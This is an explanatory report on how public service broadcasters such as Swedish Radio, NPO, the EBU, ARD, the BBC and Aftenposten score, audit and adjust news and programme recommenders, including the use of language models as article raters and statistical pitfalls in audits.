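In September 2020, the 26 local newsrooms began letting the software order their news. Digital editors had previously ordered stories by hand across about 40 playlists and websites. Rating each story is probably much less work. According to Zachrison, the broadcaster produces hundreds of stories a day. If each rating took 20 seconds, rating 300 stories would take 100 minutes across the whole organisation.

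Local desks initially rated most items "standard", which was a problem because age determines the order when nearly every clip starts with the same score. The result is close to a newest-first list, whatever values the formula contains.

The ratings also changed the journalism. Zachrison reports that reporters left the office more often, and *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, found the same. It concludes that the system affected the organisation mainly through its rating categories rather than its sorting. Reporters worked to convey a particular place, and the sense of being there, through sound. This suits a broadcaster with a duty to be distinctive, but it ties public value to a style of radio. A clear studio explanation of a new pension law would earn few points for public service values and need a high magnitude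 rating to compensate.

Autentika, a consultancy, reports that stories with the broadcaster's public service values get 28% more engagement. But the software gives these stories better positions, so the figure doesn't show that listeners prefer them. Editors may also tick more boxes for stories that are better in other ways. A fair comparison would have to place similar stories in the same position or vary their positions at random.

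The system was still running in 2024. The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) describes the same three criteria and reports that the system saves time in 33 newsrooms. In *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news*, Gartry (2024) found that newsrooms had received it well, though some digital staff called it a "straitjacket". Some pinned stories to the top or changed publication times. Because the score depends on a clip's age, a later time makes an old story count as new. The list of values seems to have changed, since Gartry's version includes new perspectives and independent viewpoints.

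### NPO's viewers

NPO, the organisation that oversees Dutch public broadcasting, instead polls thousands of people a day through a mobile app about the public value of what they have watched, according to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025). The market research company GfK lists NPO and the BBC as clients for a daily online questionnaire, in which a representative panel answers standard questions about each programme they have seen. The results arrive 48 hours after broadcast, which is too late for most news but soon enough for a drama that stays in the catalogue for a year.

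*Values in Public Service Media Recommenders* (Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten) describes how NPO Start, the broadcaster's streaming site, began using viewers' ratings in its recommender in about 2019. Viewers rated programmes on eight values, including pluriformity, which roughly means a variety of views and groups. The software combined these ratings into a public-values factor and added it to four others, each with its own weight: novelty, click-through rate, personalisation and the fraction of a programme that people watched. The effect on the site was limited, because staff chose most recommendations by hand and only the minority of visitors with an account received personalised ones.

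A factor's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. NPO's review of 2023 gives television programmes an average public value of 8.2, presumably out of ten. Suppose most programmes score between 7.9 and 8.5, while the fraction watched runs from 0.2 to 0.9. If the software divides the public value score by ten and gives both factors equal weight, two of these programmes can differ by up to 0.06 on public value and 0.7 on the fraction watched. The fraction watched would then count almost twelve times as much, despite the equal weights. Rescaling both factors to the same spread fixes this, but it also magnifies any random error in the survey.

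That error is largest for programmes with few viewers. If 30 panel members rated a documentary and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error on the average is about half a point either way (2 × 1.5 ÷ √30). That is nearly the whole range in the example.

Harbers and colleagues also found that the people who had to use the survey's values had difficulty applying them. NPO wanted pluriformity to play a larger part in a redesigned recommender, but the developers did not know how to turn it into software and did not think that was their job. Other members of the project struggled to imagine what the developers needed. Most of the viewers interviewed had never heard the word "pluriformity" or knew it only vaguely.

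### A representative survey: the civic ground truth proposal

NPO's method captures ratings only from people who have watched a programme. Meese and Herbertson, at RMIT University in Melbourne, propose a five-step plan to survey a representative sample of Australians about news and then estimate scores for articles nobody has rated. The software would learn from citizens' judgements of how much a story matters to society. Engineers call the labels that software learns from "ground truth".

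1. Collect every article published on the commercial site News.com.au in one month, using only what any visitor can see, such as the headline, picture, author and date.
2. Calculate features of each headline. Prominence comes from the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and places it names, sentiment from its emotional wording, and surprise from how rarely its phrases occur together. Others measure how far it resembles clickbait.
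3. Group similar articles by *k*-means clustering. The software starts with *k* central points, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its articles, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. Draw articles from every group and have a nationally representative panel rate them for personal interest, public interest and more specific kinds of public value. The survey also asks about respondents' own civic attitudes.
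5. Train a model to predict the ratings from the features, and use it to score other articles.

Grouping articles reduces the number of raters needed. Suppose researchers sort a month's 5,000 articles into 20 groups and draw ten from each. If 2,000 people rate ten articles apiece, each of the 200 sampled articles gets 100 ratings. Getting 100 ratings for each of the 5,000 articles would take 50,000 people.

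The last step is the most likely to fail because it assumes that stories with similar headlines have similar public value. "Minister quits over missing millions" and "Coach quits over missing millions" could have similar features if both people were equally famous, but most people would probably think the minister's story mattered more to society. Prominence also favours celebrities, as Meese and Herbertson acknowledge. A model given the full text might do better, but they deliberately used only information available from any news site.

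The paper sets out a plan and contains no survey results. The researchers had nearly finished the questionnaire and the collection of articles, but still had to run and evaluate the survey. They eventually want to use the scores to re-rank recommendations.

### Software as a rater

Labelling topics is the easiest of these tasks to automate. Editors label a few thousand articles, and a classifier learns which patterns of words go with each label. It then gives a new article a probability for each topic, such as 0.8 for health and 0.15 for politics. News values are harder to identify, and software often relies on rough signs of them, such as the Wikipedia views in the Australian plan. Viewpoints are harder still, because the software has to work out what the issue is, who holds the view and whether the article supports it. For example, an article may quote a minister calling a tax cut "reckless"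 without opposing the cut itself.

A large language model can attempt all three from a written definition, without thousands of labelled examples. The EBU uses this approach in its Public Service Algorithm, which according to EBU slides grew out of a partnership between Swedish Radio and France Télévisions. The algorithm is meant to help editors choose stories from A European Perspective, a news exchange between public broadcasters that receives about 2,000 stories a day. At two minutes a story, rating them all by hand would take about 67 hours every day.

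In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025), both of the EBU, compared eight language models with 27 editors from European public broadcasters. They used English translations of 30 articles drawn at random from the exchange. Editors and models rated each article for in-depth analysis, diversity, cross-border relevance and being forward-looking, which means describing constructive responses to a problem. The models had to give a reason before each score, partly so that journalists could check it.

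Scores ran from 0 to 5, with one point for each item on a checklist. The diversity checklist gives one point each for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, a disadvantaged age group or disability, and a gender or sexual minority. It adds one for personal testimony and one for explaining the group's vulnerability or how the issue affects it. A report on the eviction of a Roma family, with the family's own account and an explanation of the discrimination they face, would earn three points. It could earn five only if it also dealt with age or disability and gender or sexuality. The checklist is easy to apply, but it measures how many kinds of disadvantage a story covers more than what the story adds to public understanding.

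The table compares each model's five highest-rated articles with the editors' five. The last column shows NDCG, the ranking score used in offline tests, with the editors' average ratings as the relevance scores.

| Model | Articles shared with the editors' top five | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.91 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.82 |
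| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.81 |
| WizardLM-2 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.51 |

Five articles picked at random would include fewer than one of the editors' choices on average (5 × 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.8), so the best models' selections clearly reflected something that editors value. Model size was a poor guide to quality, since the small Mistral NeMo did far better than Mistral Large. The models agreed with editors more on in-depth analysis and cross-border relevance than on the other two criteria, and they tended to give lower diversity scores than the editors.

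Thirty articles is a very small sample, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the overlap for the best two models as 75%, although four out of five is 80%. It also reports over 4,000 ratings by editors, when 30 editors rating 30 articles on four criteria could produce at most 3,600. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

Averaging several models may not cancel out their errors. Six of the eight models put article 28 in their top five, although the editors did not, and averaging would have kept it there. The article may have been sixth on the editors' list, so this is not necessarily a bad mistake, but it suggests that different models can share tendencies.

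The EBU consulted journalists on the tool at a workshop in Aarhus (EBU, *AI-assisted news production and curation in the spotlight at editors’ workshop*, 2025) and chose its news site YEP News for the first use. According to YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, editors can see the criteria behind each score and change the score, and their changes help improve the system. The site was testing the tool to preselect articles for its page. However, people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, so a low rate of corrections is weak evidence that the scores are right. A better check is to have editors rate a sample of articles before they see the software's scores.

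### Three raters and one average

Suppose three editors rate two articles for diversity on the 0 to 5 scale, and the recommender promotes anything that averages 3 or more.

| | Editor 1 | Editor 2 | Editor 3 | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article on sign-language teaching | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Article on a Roma settlement | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The software treats these articles identically, but the editors agree that the first is fairly good, and none of them thinks that of the second. Editor 3 may have given the second article 0 because it describes the settlement without quoting anyone who lives there. If so, the editors disagree about what diversity means, and averaging their scores to 3 settles the disagreement without anyone noticing. If only one editor were on duty, whether the article was promoted would depend on which editor it was.

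A team can avoid this by storing every rating and sending items whose ratings differ widely, say by three points or more, to an editor for discussion. If the same disagreement keeps recurring, the definition probably needs rewriting.

The EBU's editors differed in this way. One editor's average scores ranged from 0.18 to 1.89, depending on the criterion, while another's were 3.7 for cross-border relevance and 3.2 for diversity. Mel and Noir still report fairly high reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between articles. A value of 1 would mean that the raters added no noise. Their figures are for the average of the whole panel. The estimated reliability of one editor is *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*), where *R* is the panel's figure and *k* is the number of editors. The last column assumes that 15 editors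 rated enough articles to count.

| Criterion | Panel average | One editor (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Diversity | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Forward-looking | 0.75 | 0.16 |

With ten editors, the estimates would range from 0.23 to 0.62. Either way, one editor's view of whether a story is forward-looking is mostly noise, but the average of a large panel is usable. This is a problem for systems like Swedish Radio's, where a duty editor sets the values for each clip. Colleagues who share a newsroom and discuss their ratings probably agree more than editors from across Europe, but a broadcaster should check this before it uses single ratings to rank its news.

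### Inflated, lopsided and drifting scores

Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. Swedish Radio's desks rate their own stories, which gives them a reason to be generous, especially once managers look at the results. *Managing Public Service*, based on observation and interviews with managers, found that the broadcaster used the rating project to generate data about journalists' work for various purposes besides sorting news. The later ethnography also describes continuous auditing. Zachrison reported too many middling ratings in 2020, so inflation is more a risk here than a documented problem. To check for inflation, an editor from another desk could rate a random sample of clips without seeing the original scores. If the home desk rates 30% of them "large" and the outside editor rates 15% that way, the home desk is probably inflating its scores, although it may also know better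 what matters locally.

Audience scores can overstate a programme's wider appeal, because people mostly watch what they expect to like. If 10% of a panel watches a documentary about chess and gives it 9, while the other 90% would have given it 6, the survey score is 9 but the average for the whole panel would be 6.3 (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6). A recommender is largely meant to suggest programmes to people who have not chosen them, so it may need the lower figure.

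Asking everyone creates the opposite problem. Suppose the 5% of people who speak Frisian rate a Frisian-language programme 9 and everybody else rates it 5. Its national average is 5.2, so a quiz that everyone rates 7 ranks above it, even on the pages of Frisian speakers. A survey of viewers would give the programme a higher score, because most of its viewers would be Frisian speakers. Each method partly corrects the other's error, and a broadcaster that can afford both can learn from the difference between the two scores.

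Meese and Herbertson hope to prevent majority opinion from overriding minorities by producing several scores for people with different civic priorities. The recommender would then need a way to choose a score for each user. At NPO, the project team had agreed not to collect users' age, gender or ethnicity and to rely on what they watched. That protects privacy, but it gives the software little evidence for choosing a score for a Frisian speaker who has so far watched only football.

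Scores can also drift as editors become stricter or more lenient, a panel's membership changes, or a supplier replaces one version of a language model with another. Even an unchanged model may give the same article different scores on different days. Unlike the planned fall in a Swedish clip's score as it ages, drift changes what a score means, so a rise in average public value from one year to the next might reflect better programmes or more lenient scoring.

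To tell whether a change in scores comes from the items or the raters, a team can have a fixed set of perhaps 50 items rated again every few months, mixed in with new ones. If the average score for this set rises from 2.1 to 2.6, the change comes from the raters. They should judge each story as of its publication date, since a report on a new virus may look far more important a year later. When a language model does the rating, the test takes minutes, so teams should run it whenever they switch versions.

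## Auditing a running recommender

An audit is a structured check of what a system recommends, and to whom, against a stated standard. Scores for items and measures for lists don't amount to an audit until somebody compares them with that standard. A recommender needs auditing even if its code hasn't changed for a year, because the catalogue, the audience and the data it learns from still change.

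### From a standard to a cause

Suppose a broadcaster suspects that its home page shows too little cultural content. The auditor states the standard, chooses a baseline, collects the recommendation lists, compares groups of users, checks whether chance could explain the differences, and then looks for the cause. The figures in this example are invented.

The standard is that culture should fill at least 10% of the recommended places on the home page each week. The auditor should write this down before looking at the data, because five measures and ten groups of users give 50 results to choose from, and some will look reassuring by chance. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars, registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, partly because earlier audits had often involved arbitrary choices that nobody disclosed.

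In the example, culture gets 6% of the places, so the page misses the standard. Baselines help to show why.

| Baseline | Culture's share | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 16% | Whether the service promotes culture less than it supplies it | An expired news clip counts as much as a new film |
| Random draw from items that pass the business rules | 12% | How much the rules remove before any ranking | Nobody would want this page |
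| Newest first | 11% | How the ranking compares with an order anyone can check | It favours whatever the broadcaster publishes most often |
| Editors' selection | 8% | Whether the software departs from editors' judgement | Editors have habits too, and may have chosen for a different purpose |

Here the business rules reduce culture's share from 16% to 12%, and the ranking then reduces it to 6%. The editors also miss the standard, so giving the page back to them would not be enough to meet it.

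The auditor should collect the lists that users actually received, after all rules and re-ranking were applied, along with each item's position. The collection should also include hand-picked rows, since users see them on the same page as automated ones.

The auditor should then compare groups of users, because an average can hide differences between them. If culture makes up 18% of recommendations for the fifth of users who recently played a culture programme and 3% for everyone else, the average is still 6%. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) summarises studies of music recommenders in which the effects of popularity bias differed between listeners with mainstream and unusual tastes, and between men and women.

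To judge whether a gap between groups could be due to chance, the auditor should count each person once, however many recommendations they receive. A common method, the bootstrap, draws a new sample from the real users, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. If the middle 95% of the results from a thousand rounds all lie on the same side of zero, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the auditor makes 20 comparisons where no real differences exist, about one will pass this test. With millions of users, almost any gap will pass, however small, so a large service needs to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

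Labelling errors can make a ranking look biased, so the labels are worth checking first. In the restaurant audit, venues listed by outside data providers initially seemed to have an advantage, with an odds ratio of 1.70 (1 means no difference). After the researchers corrected errors in matching restaurant names, the ratio was 0.84 and no longer distinguishable from 1. Results for broadcasters can also depend on the labels used. Hauck, Manzoor and Pagel's *Effects of Human-curated Content on Diversity in PSM* measured how alike the films were in rows filled by ARD's editors. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.52 using the editors' genre labels but 0.30 using those of a public film database.

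If the labels are sound, the auditor can change one rule or setting at a time and run the ranking again.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Internal logs | Every list, and which rule or model produced it | What users would have done with other lists |
| Test accounts | How the page responds to habits the auditor chose | How many real users get such a page |
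| Data donated by users | What real people received | The effect of one factor at a time, or the experience of people who don't volunteer |
| Live experiments | Whether a change to the recommender caused a change in results | Anything beyond the versions, users and period tested |

Internal logs are the most complete source for an audit. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes SMACTR, a framework by Raji and colleagues for organisations that audit their own systems. Its stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. It is designed for auditors who can question engineers and read design documents.

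Outsiders seldom have that access. *Streaming Public Service Television*, a policy brief from the European research project PSM-AP, notes that public broadcasters publish no detailed data on how they arrange and personalise their streaming services. Johnson and Theodoulides report in *Building an evidence base for public service media* that, for a study of four British services, Channel 4 shared its catalogue data and the BBC shared some aggregated user data in confidence, but the others did not respond. The team had to write two data-collection programs for each service. Johnson and Theodoulides argue that if regulators rely on broadcasters' own reports, broadcasters in effect assess their own performance.

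Test accounts, also called sock puppets, let outsiders control what the recommender learns about a user, but they are less reliable than they look. Repeating earlier audits took Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues about nine person-months (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). An earlier study had found that following an account influenced recommendations most. Three and a half years later, the strongest influence was how long the test account watched a video. TikTok may have changed, but the method was also a problem because following did not seem to work on TikTok's website, even for ordinary accounts. Choosing a different metric could also reverse a finding.

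The study ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically. This is worth copying because it shows how much two pages differ even when the accounts' behavior is the same.

Scripted accounts also vary less in their behaviour than people do. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had language models operate 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. Each account followed one of 14 personas. Within a persona, some accounts displayed a different age, gender or location, so any systematic difference in their feeds came from the profile, not behaviour. Averaged over all personas, the profile made almost no difference, but for some personas it changed the feed noticeably, in varying directions. About twice as many of these persona-level effects were significant as chance would produce, so perhaps half of the significant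 ones were flukes. A broadcaster could use the same design to learn whether two viewers with identical habits get different pages because one gave her age as 25 and the other as 65.

Donated data has the advantage of showing how real users behave. Auditors can collect it with a browser extension, as Milli and colleagues did for their Twitter audit, or ask people for the records that European data protection law entitles them to. But some items may disappear before they are collected, as *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) points out. On a broadcaster's service, these might be programmes whose rights have expired. Test accounts can save each item as it appears.

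### ARD's live test

In spring 2025, the German broadcaster ARD compared five ways of filling one list on its streaming service, ARD Mediathek. Hauck and colleagues, four of whom work for ARD, report that it randomly assigned 109,318 logged-in users to five groups for two weeks and gave them 1,429,439 recommendations. Three groups, each with 30% of the users, received personalised lists:

- ItemKNN, the simplest method, recommends programmes that tend to share an audience with those the user has played.
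- ALS is a form of matrix factorisation.
- Mult-dae is a neural network that learns to restore a viewing history after part of it has been deleted.

The other two groups each had 5% of users. One received random subsets of a highlights list compiled by editors, and the other received random programmes. In every group, business rules removed anything the user had already watched, news older than 48 hours, and every episode of a series except the first.

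| | Offline accuracy (NDCG) | Click-through rate | Playback rate | Coverage | Diversity | Popularity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.094 | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |
| ALS | 0.095 | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Mult-dae | 0.099 | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Editors' list | – | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Random | – | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |

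ItemKNN had the highest click-through rate, but its lead over the other personalised methods was not statistically significant. Some people click often and many never do, so the clicks amount to far fewer independent observations than the roughly 430,000 recommendations each group probably received. If every recommendation were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.04 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 0.27. The study also compared ten pairs of groups, and therefore set a stricter threshold for each pair.

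The playback rate, the average share of a video's length that people play, gives clearer evidence. ItemKNN's 49.7% was significantly higher than every other group's rate, but its lead over the other personalised methods was modest, at no more than 0.2 standard deviations. Shorter videos may explain part of the lead, since they are easier to finish, and the paper does not compare the lengths of the videos each group played.

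ItemKNN also had the best coverage and the lowest popularity share of the personalised methods. Its popularity share was 79.4%, with ARD counting the top 2% of programmes as the most popular. Even random selection scored 44.5%, because ARD mostly draws its recommendations from programmes that are already fairly popular. ItemKNN took 14 minutes to train, compared with almost four hours for Mult-dae.

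Hauck and colleagues describe the measure in the diversity column as the average cosine similarity between pairs of items, so a high score should mean that the items are alike, yet they read higher scores as more diverse. Hauck's earlier paper on film rows treats high cosine similarity as low diversity. The random lists suggest that the reading is right and the description wrong, because programmes drawn at random should be the least alike and these lists scored highest. ARD may have subtracted the similarity from 1 without saying so. ItemKNN's lists were the least diverse of all five if higher scores mean more diversity, and the most diverse if the description is correct, although the personalised methods differed by only 0.03.

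### Why the editors did so badly

ARD's test does not show that its software is three times as good as its editors. Editors normally replace items, but their list stayed the same for the whole two weeks, so regular visitors kept seeing programmes they had already passed over. Editors also normally decide which item goes first, but the test gave each user a random subset. Some of the highlights may also have appeared elsewhere on the page.

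The 3.6% coverage mostly reflects the length of the list. If editors had replaced the whole list every day without repeating a programme, they would have covered about 50% of the catalogue in 14 days. A fairer baseline would be a list that editors maintain as usual, in their own order and in the same position on the page. Everyone would still see the same list, so it might still get fewer clicks than a personalised one.

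An older study, *Do not blame it on the algorithm* (Möller, Trilling and colleagues, 2018), gave editors a more realistic role. It took 1,000 articles that the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published in September 2016, along with the further articles its editors had recommended beside each one. It then simulated six other recommendation methods, each choosing three articles at a time from a pool of 21,973. One method chose at random, one by popularity, and the others by similar content or similar readers, with or without the reading histories of 500 users.

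The methods' recommendations differed little in topic, tone or political content, and the software's selections were roughly as diverse as the editors'. Collaborative filtering produced the least variety of topics when it used only the article on the screen, and the most when it used people's whole reading histories. These results were useful evidence against the then-common assumption that personalisation must narrow what people see.

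The editors often chose articles from the same section as the one on the page. A box beside an article usually exists to offer related reading, so this apparent lack of diversity may not be a fault. The study also used only one quality newspaper and did not measure viewpoints. Because it simulated a single round of recommendations, it could not show a feedback loop. Möller and colleagues warned that niche subjects, already under-represented, could become even rarer over time.

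### Separating the system's bias from users' choices

If people mostly watch entertainment on a public service, the recommender may have promoted it or they may prefer it. In *Let Me Entertain You*, de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations using 2022 data from one of Germany's largest public video services. They sorted videos into categories from the broadcasters' legal remit. They counted the difference between what was available and what the service recommended as the system's bias, and the difference between what it recommended and what people clicked as the users' bias.

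| | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available, by number of videos | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Available, by total length | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Recommended by editors | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Clicks on editors' recommendations | 11% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Recommended by the algorithm | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Clicks on the algorithm's recommendations | 38% | under 1% | 8% | 54% |
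| Clicks after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

The system's bias was much larger than the users'. For the recommendations to match the catalogue, about half of them would have had to be in a different category, whether editors or the algorithm made them. For the clicks to match the recommendations, only about one in ten would have had to be in a different category. Editors favoured entertainment more strongly than the algorithm did. de Zoeten and colleagues conclude that recommendations largely determine what people watch, and suggest testing a larger role for the algorithm.

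The size of the system's bias depends on the baseline. Information makes up 42% of the videos but 22% of the running time, because news clips are short. Measured against running time, the share of recommendations in the wrong category falls from about half to about 39% for editors and 33% for the algorithm. Even running time is a doubtful standard for news, since a service should not recommend last week's bulletin as often as this week's. Still, 6% and 3% both look low compared with the schedules of Germany's two main public television channels, where information took up about a third of the time, excluding culture, for which no figures were available.

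The study also does not fully separate the system from its users. Part of what it counts as the system's bias may be users' taste, because a personalised algorithm learns from earlier clicks and editors know what their audience likes. Searches give some idea of that taste, and 66% of the clicks after a search went to entertainment. To find out how far recommendations shape viewing, the service would have to vary the mix of recommended programmes at random.

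The broadcaster supplied no data on its editors' recommendations, so the researchers recovered them from the Internet Archive, which had complete pages for only 11 of the 15 days. They also left out advice, a fifth category in the remit, because it received less than 1% of recommendations and clicks. Leaving it out is reasonable in a statistical comparison, but in an audit that low share would be one of the main findings, unless poor labels explain it.

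### Arts, international and religious programmes in Britain

*Behind the Screen* (Benest, Birchall and colleagues, 2025) used test accounts to examine BBC iPlayer, ITVX, Channel 4 and Channel 5. It looked at programmes about the arts, international issues, and religion and belief, three subjects that the Media Act 2024 had removed from the list British public service broadcasters must cover. It did not count news bulletins.

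The researchers created four accounts on each service. Three each watched only one of these genres, and a fourth, "general" account watched only the programmes the home page promoted most prominently. Each account watched two programmes a week for about three months. Software then recorded the accounts' home pages and the page shown to signed-out visitors every day for six weeks in April and May 2025. The researchers scored each programme's prominence by its position and picture size, adjusted the formula using BBC data on how people use the page, and counted how many of the top 100 programmes belonged to the three genres.

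iPlayer showed signed-out visitors 20 such programmes in the top 100. It showed the general account nine, with none in the top ten. It showed the three specialist accounts more than it showed signed-out visitors, especially in each account's own genre. On the commercial services, viewing habits made little difference. The number of these programmes fell under personalisation only on iPlayer, and only for the general account, which had shown no interest in these genres.

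Benest and colleagues also compare the services by how many of their arts, international and religious programmes reached the top 100, and conclude that iPlayer did about as well as Channel 4 and Channel 5. This comparison is unfair to iPlayer because its catalogue is larger, so more programmes compete for the same 100 places. The last column shows the results expected if every programme had an equal chance of reaching the top 100.

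| | Programmes in catalogue (approximate) | Programmes from the three genres in the top 100, signed out | Share of the genres' programmes that reached the top 100 | Share with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPlayer | 3,000 | 20 | 3% | 3.3% |
| Channel 4 | 2,200 | 5 | 2% | 4.5% |
| Channel 5 | 1,500 | 4 | 2% | 6.7% |
| ITVX | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 6.7% |

By this standard, iPlayer's signed-out page represented the genres roughly in proportion to their share of its catalogue, and the commercial services under-represented them. The estimates are rough because the researchers classified by hand a sample of a tenth of each catalogue. They couldn't rely on the services' own labels, which were inconsistent. For example, the BBC's religious commissioning unit ordered both *Growing Up Jewish* and *The Holy Land and Us*, but iPlayer listed only the first as factual.

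The fall from 20 to nine is large, but there was only one general account on iPlayer. An identical second account would have shown how much such pages vary by chance. The accounts also differed in stated age: the arts and international accounts were under 35, and the general and religious ones were older. Age alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the religious account still saw more of these genres than the signed-out visitor. Outsiders also can't tell whether the ranking demoted arts programmes or whether new personalised rows pushed the editors' rows down the page.

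Other evidence makes the difference between iPlayer and the commercial services plausible. *Not That Personal* (2026) compared test accounts on six European public streaming services in November 2023 and found strong personalisation only on iPlayer.

### When engagement and the mission conflict

ARD's test provides the best evidence that engagement and public value need not conflict. Of its three personalised methods, the one that kept viewers watching longest also recommended the largest part of the catalogue and relied least on hits. Grün reports that in ZDF's early experience, forcing different programmes into the lists also helped business measures, though his slides give no figures. A broadcaster that chose Mult-dae for its offline score would have given up some engagement and some public value.

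Mult-dae may have won the offline test because it recommended more popular titles than the other two. This raises the score when a test counts matches with past plays, even if viewers would have found those titles anyway. The live rules, such as the one that allowed only first episodes, may also have removed some of its successful guesses. The difference may also be partly luck, since Mult-dae led by only about 5% on a single split of the data. Hauck and colleagues did not test these explanations.

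ARD's three methods are too few to establish a general rule. The random lists had the best coverage and the fewest clicks, so there is eventually a trade-off between the two. The test also did not measure subject matter. A recommender could cover 78.6% of a catalogue and still recommend almost no information content.

The German genre study suggests that the answer varies by subject. Culture made up 6% of the recommendations in the algorithm's rows but 8% of the clicks. In the editors' rows, which were the same for everyone, it made up 8% of the recommendations but only 4% of the clicks. It also accounted for 18% of the clicks after a search. Recommending more culture to people who like it might therefore raise engagement as well as serve the remit. Information is a harder case, because it made up only 3% of the recommendations in the algorithm's rows and an even smaller share of the clicks.

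For the arts, international and religious genres on iPlayer, personalisation helped viewers who had already chosen such programmes but made others less likely to come across them. The BBC Charter's aim of encouraging people to explore new subjects is mainly about those other viewers. The study did not measure engagement, so it cannot show whether the BBC would lose any viewing by giving the general account more arts programmes, but it does show where viewing and the Charter's aim might conflict. An auditor should report each genre's share separately for people who have never played it, because the average across all users can rise while the share shown to these people falls.

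## Changing what the recommender promotes

When an audit finds too little culture on the home page, the team can respond in several ways. The smallest change is to install a different model, and the largest are to change what the software learns from and how it tries out new items. Smaller changes are usually quicker to make and easier to reverse, so it makes sense to try them first.

### A different model or a different rule

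Replacing one model with another is sometimes enough, as ItemKNN's lead in ARD's live test showed. ZDF tried a replacement to save energy in "Next Video", which suggests what to watch when a programme ends. It compared a model that learns from the order in which people watch things with one based on a small language model. In preliminary results that Grün reports, the two split the clicks almost equally (51% and 49%), but the language model used an estimated 99% less energy for training and 93% less for producing recommendations.

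Replacing the model requires no public value scores or new formula, but the team can choose only among the mixes of programmes that the available models happen to produce. ItemKNN has no setting for how strongly it favours less popular programmes, and its advantage may disappear when the catalogue changes.

Business rules offer more direct control. For example, a team could require that one in every ten recommendations be a cultural programme. Anyone can read such a rule, and it takes effect at once. Rules that protect quality can also be good for business. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* describes a 2021 study of Japan's most popular news app. Low-quality articles on the app often attracted many clicks, but few people read them to the end. When the app limited its personalised recommendations to high-quality articles, click-through rate and sales rose.

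Rules handle borderline cases badly. A 48-hour limit on news removes a major investigation after 49 hours, just as it removes an old traffic report. Rules also accumulate. Three rules that each independently remove a fifth of the catalogue leave only 51% of it (0.8³). A rule written for one election can easily stay in force for years, so it helps to give every rule an owner and an expiry date.

### Reserved places at Aftenposten

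A reserved place is a position that editors fill by hand. It guarantees that everyone gets the same item in the same spot. But it doesn't change the ranking around it, and the item becomes outdated if nobody replaces it.

*Controlled Personalization*, a paper written partly by staff at Schibsted, describes how the company's Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten combines reserved places with rules and a weighted ranking. Editors place the first four articles on the front page and three or four others further down. They also decide which articles the software may use, following rules that guarantee a minimum number of certain types, such as opinion pieces. The software then fills as many as 90% of the remaining places. It had ranked articles by popularity (weighted at 50%), recency (25%) and recent click-through rate (25%), and the recency score also reflected a news value that journalists gave each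 article.

From 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, the newspaper randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to either this ranking or a new one. The new ranking reduced the three weights to 40%, 20% and 20%, and gave the remaining 20% to a personal score from matrix factorisation. The results cover only automatically placed articles on mobile phones.

| | Old ranking | With 20% personalisation |
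|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Article displays per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Different articles displayed per day, all readers | 142 | 245 |
| Different articles clicked per day, all readers | 128 | 229 |
| Share of clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

Most of the rise in click-through rate came from readers scrolling past fewer articles. If displays had stayed at 22.5 per reader, the extra clicks would have raised the rate only to about 53%. The paper interprets the shorter scrolling as a sign that readers needed less effort to find something interesting, which is plausible, especially since readers did not abandon more articles straight after clicking. But shorter scrolling also means each reader saw fewer headlines.

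The group as a whole saw far more of the newspaper's output, while the average reader clicked on about as many articles as before. The study predicts a better-informed readership in the long run, but these figures don't establish that.

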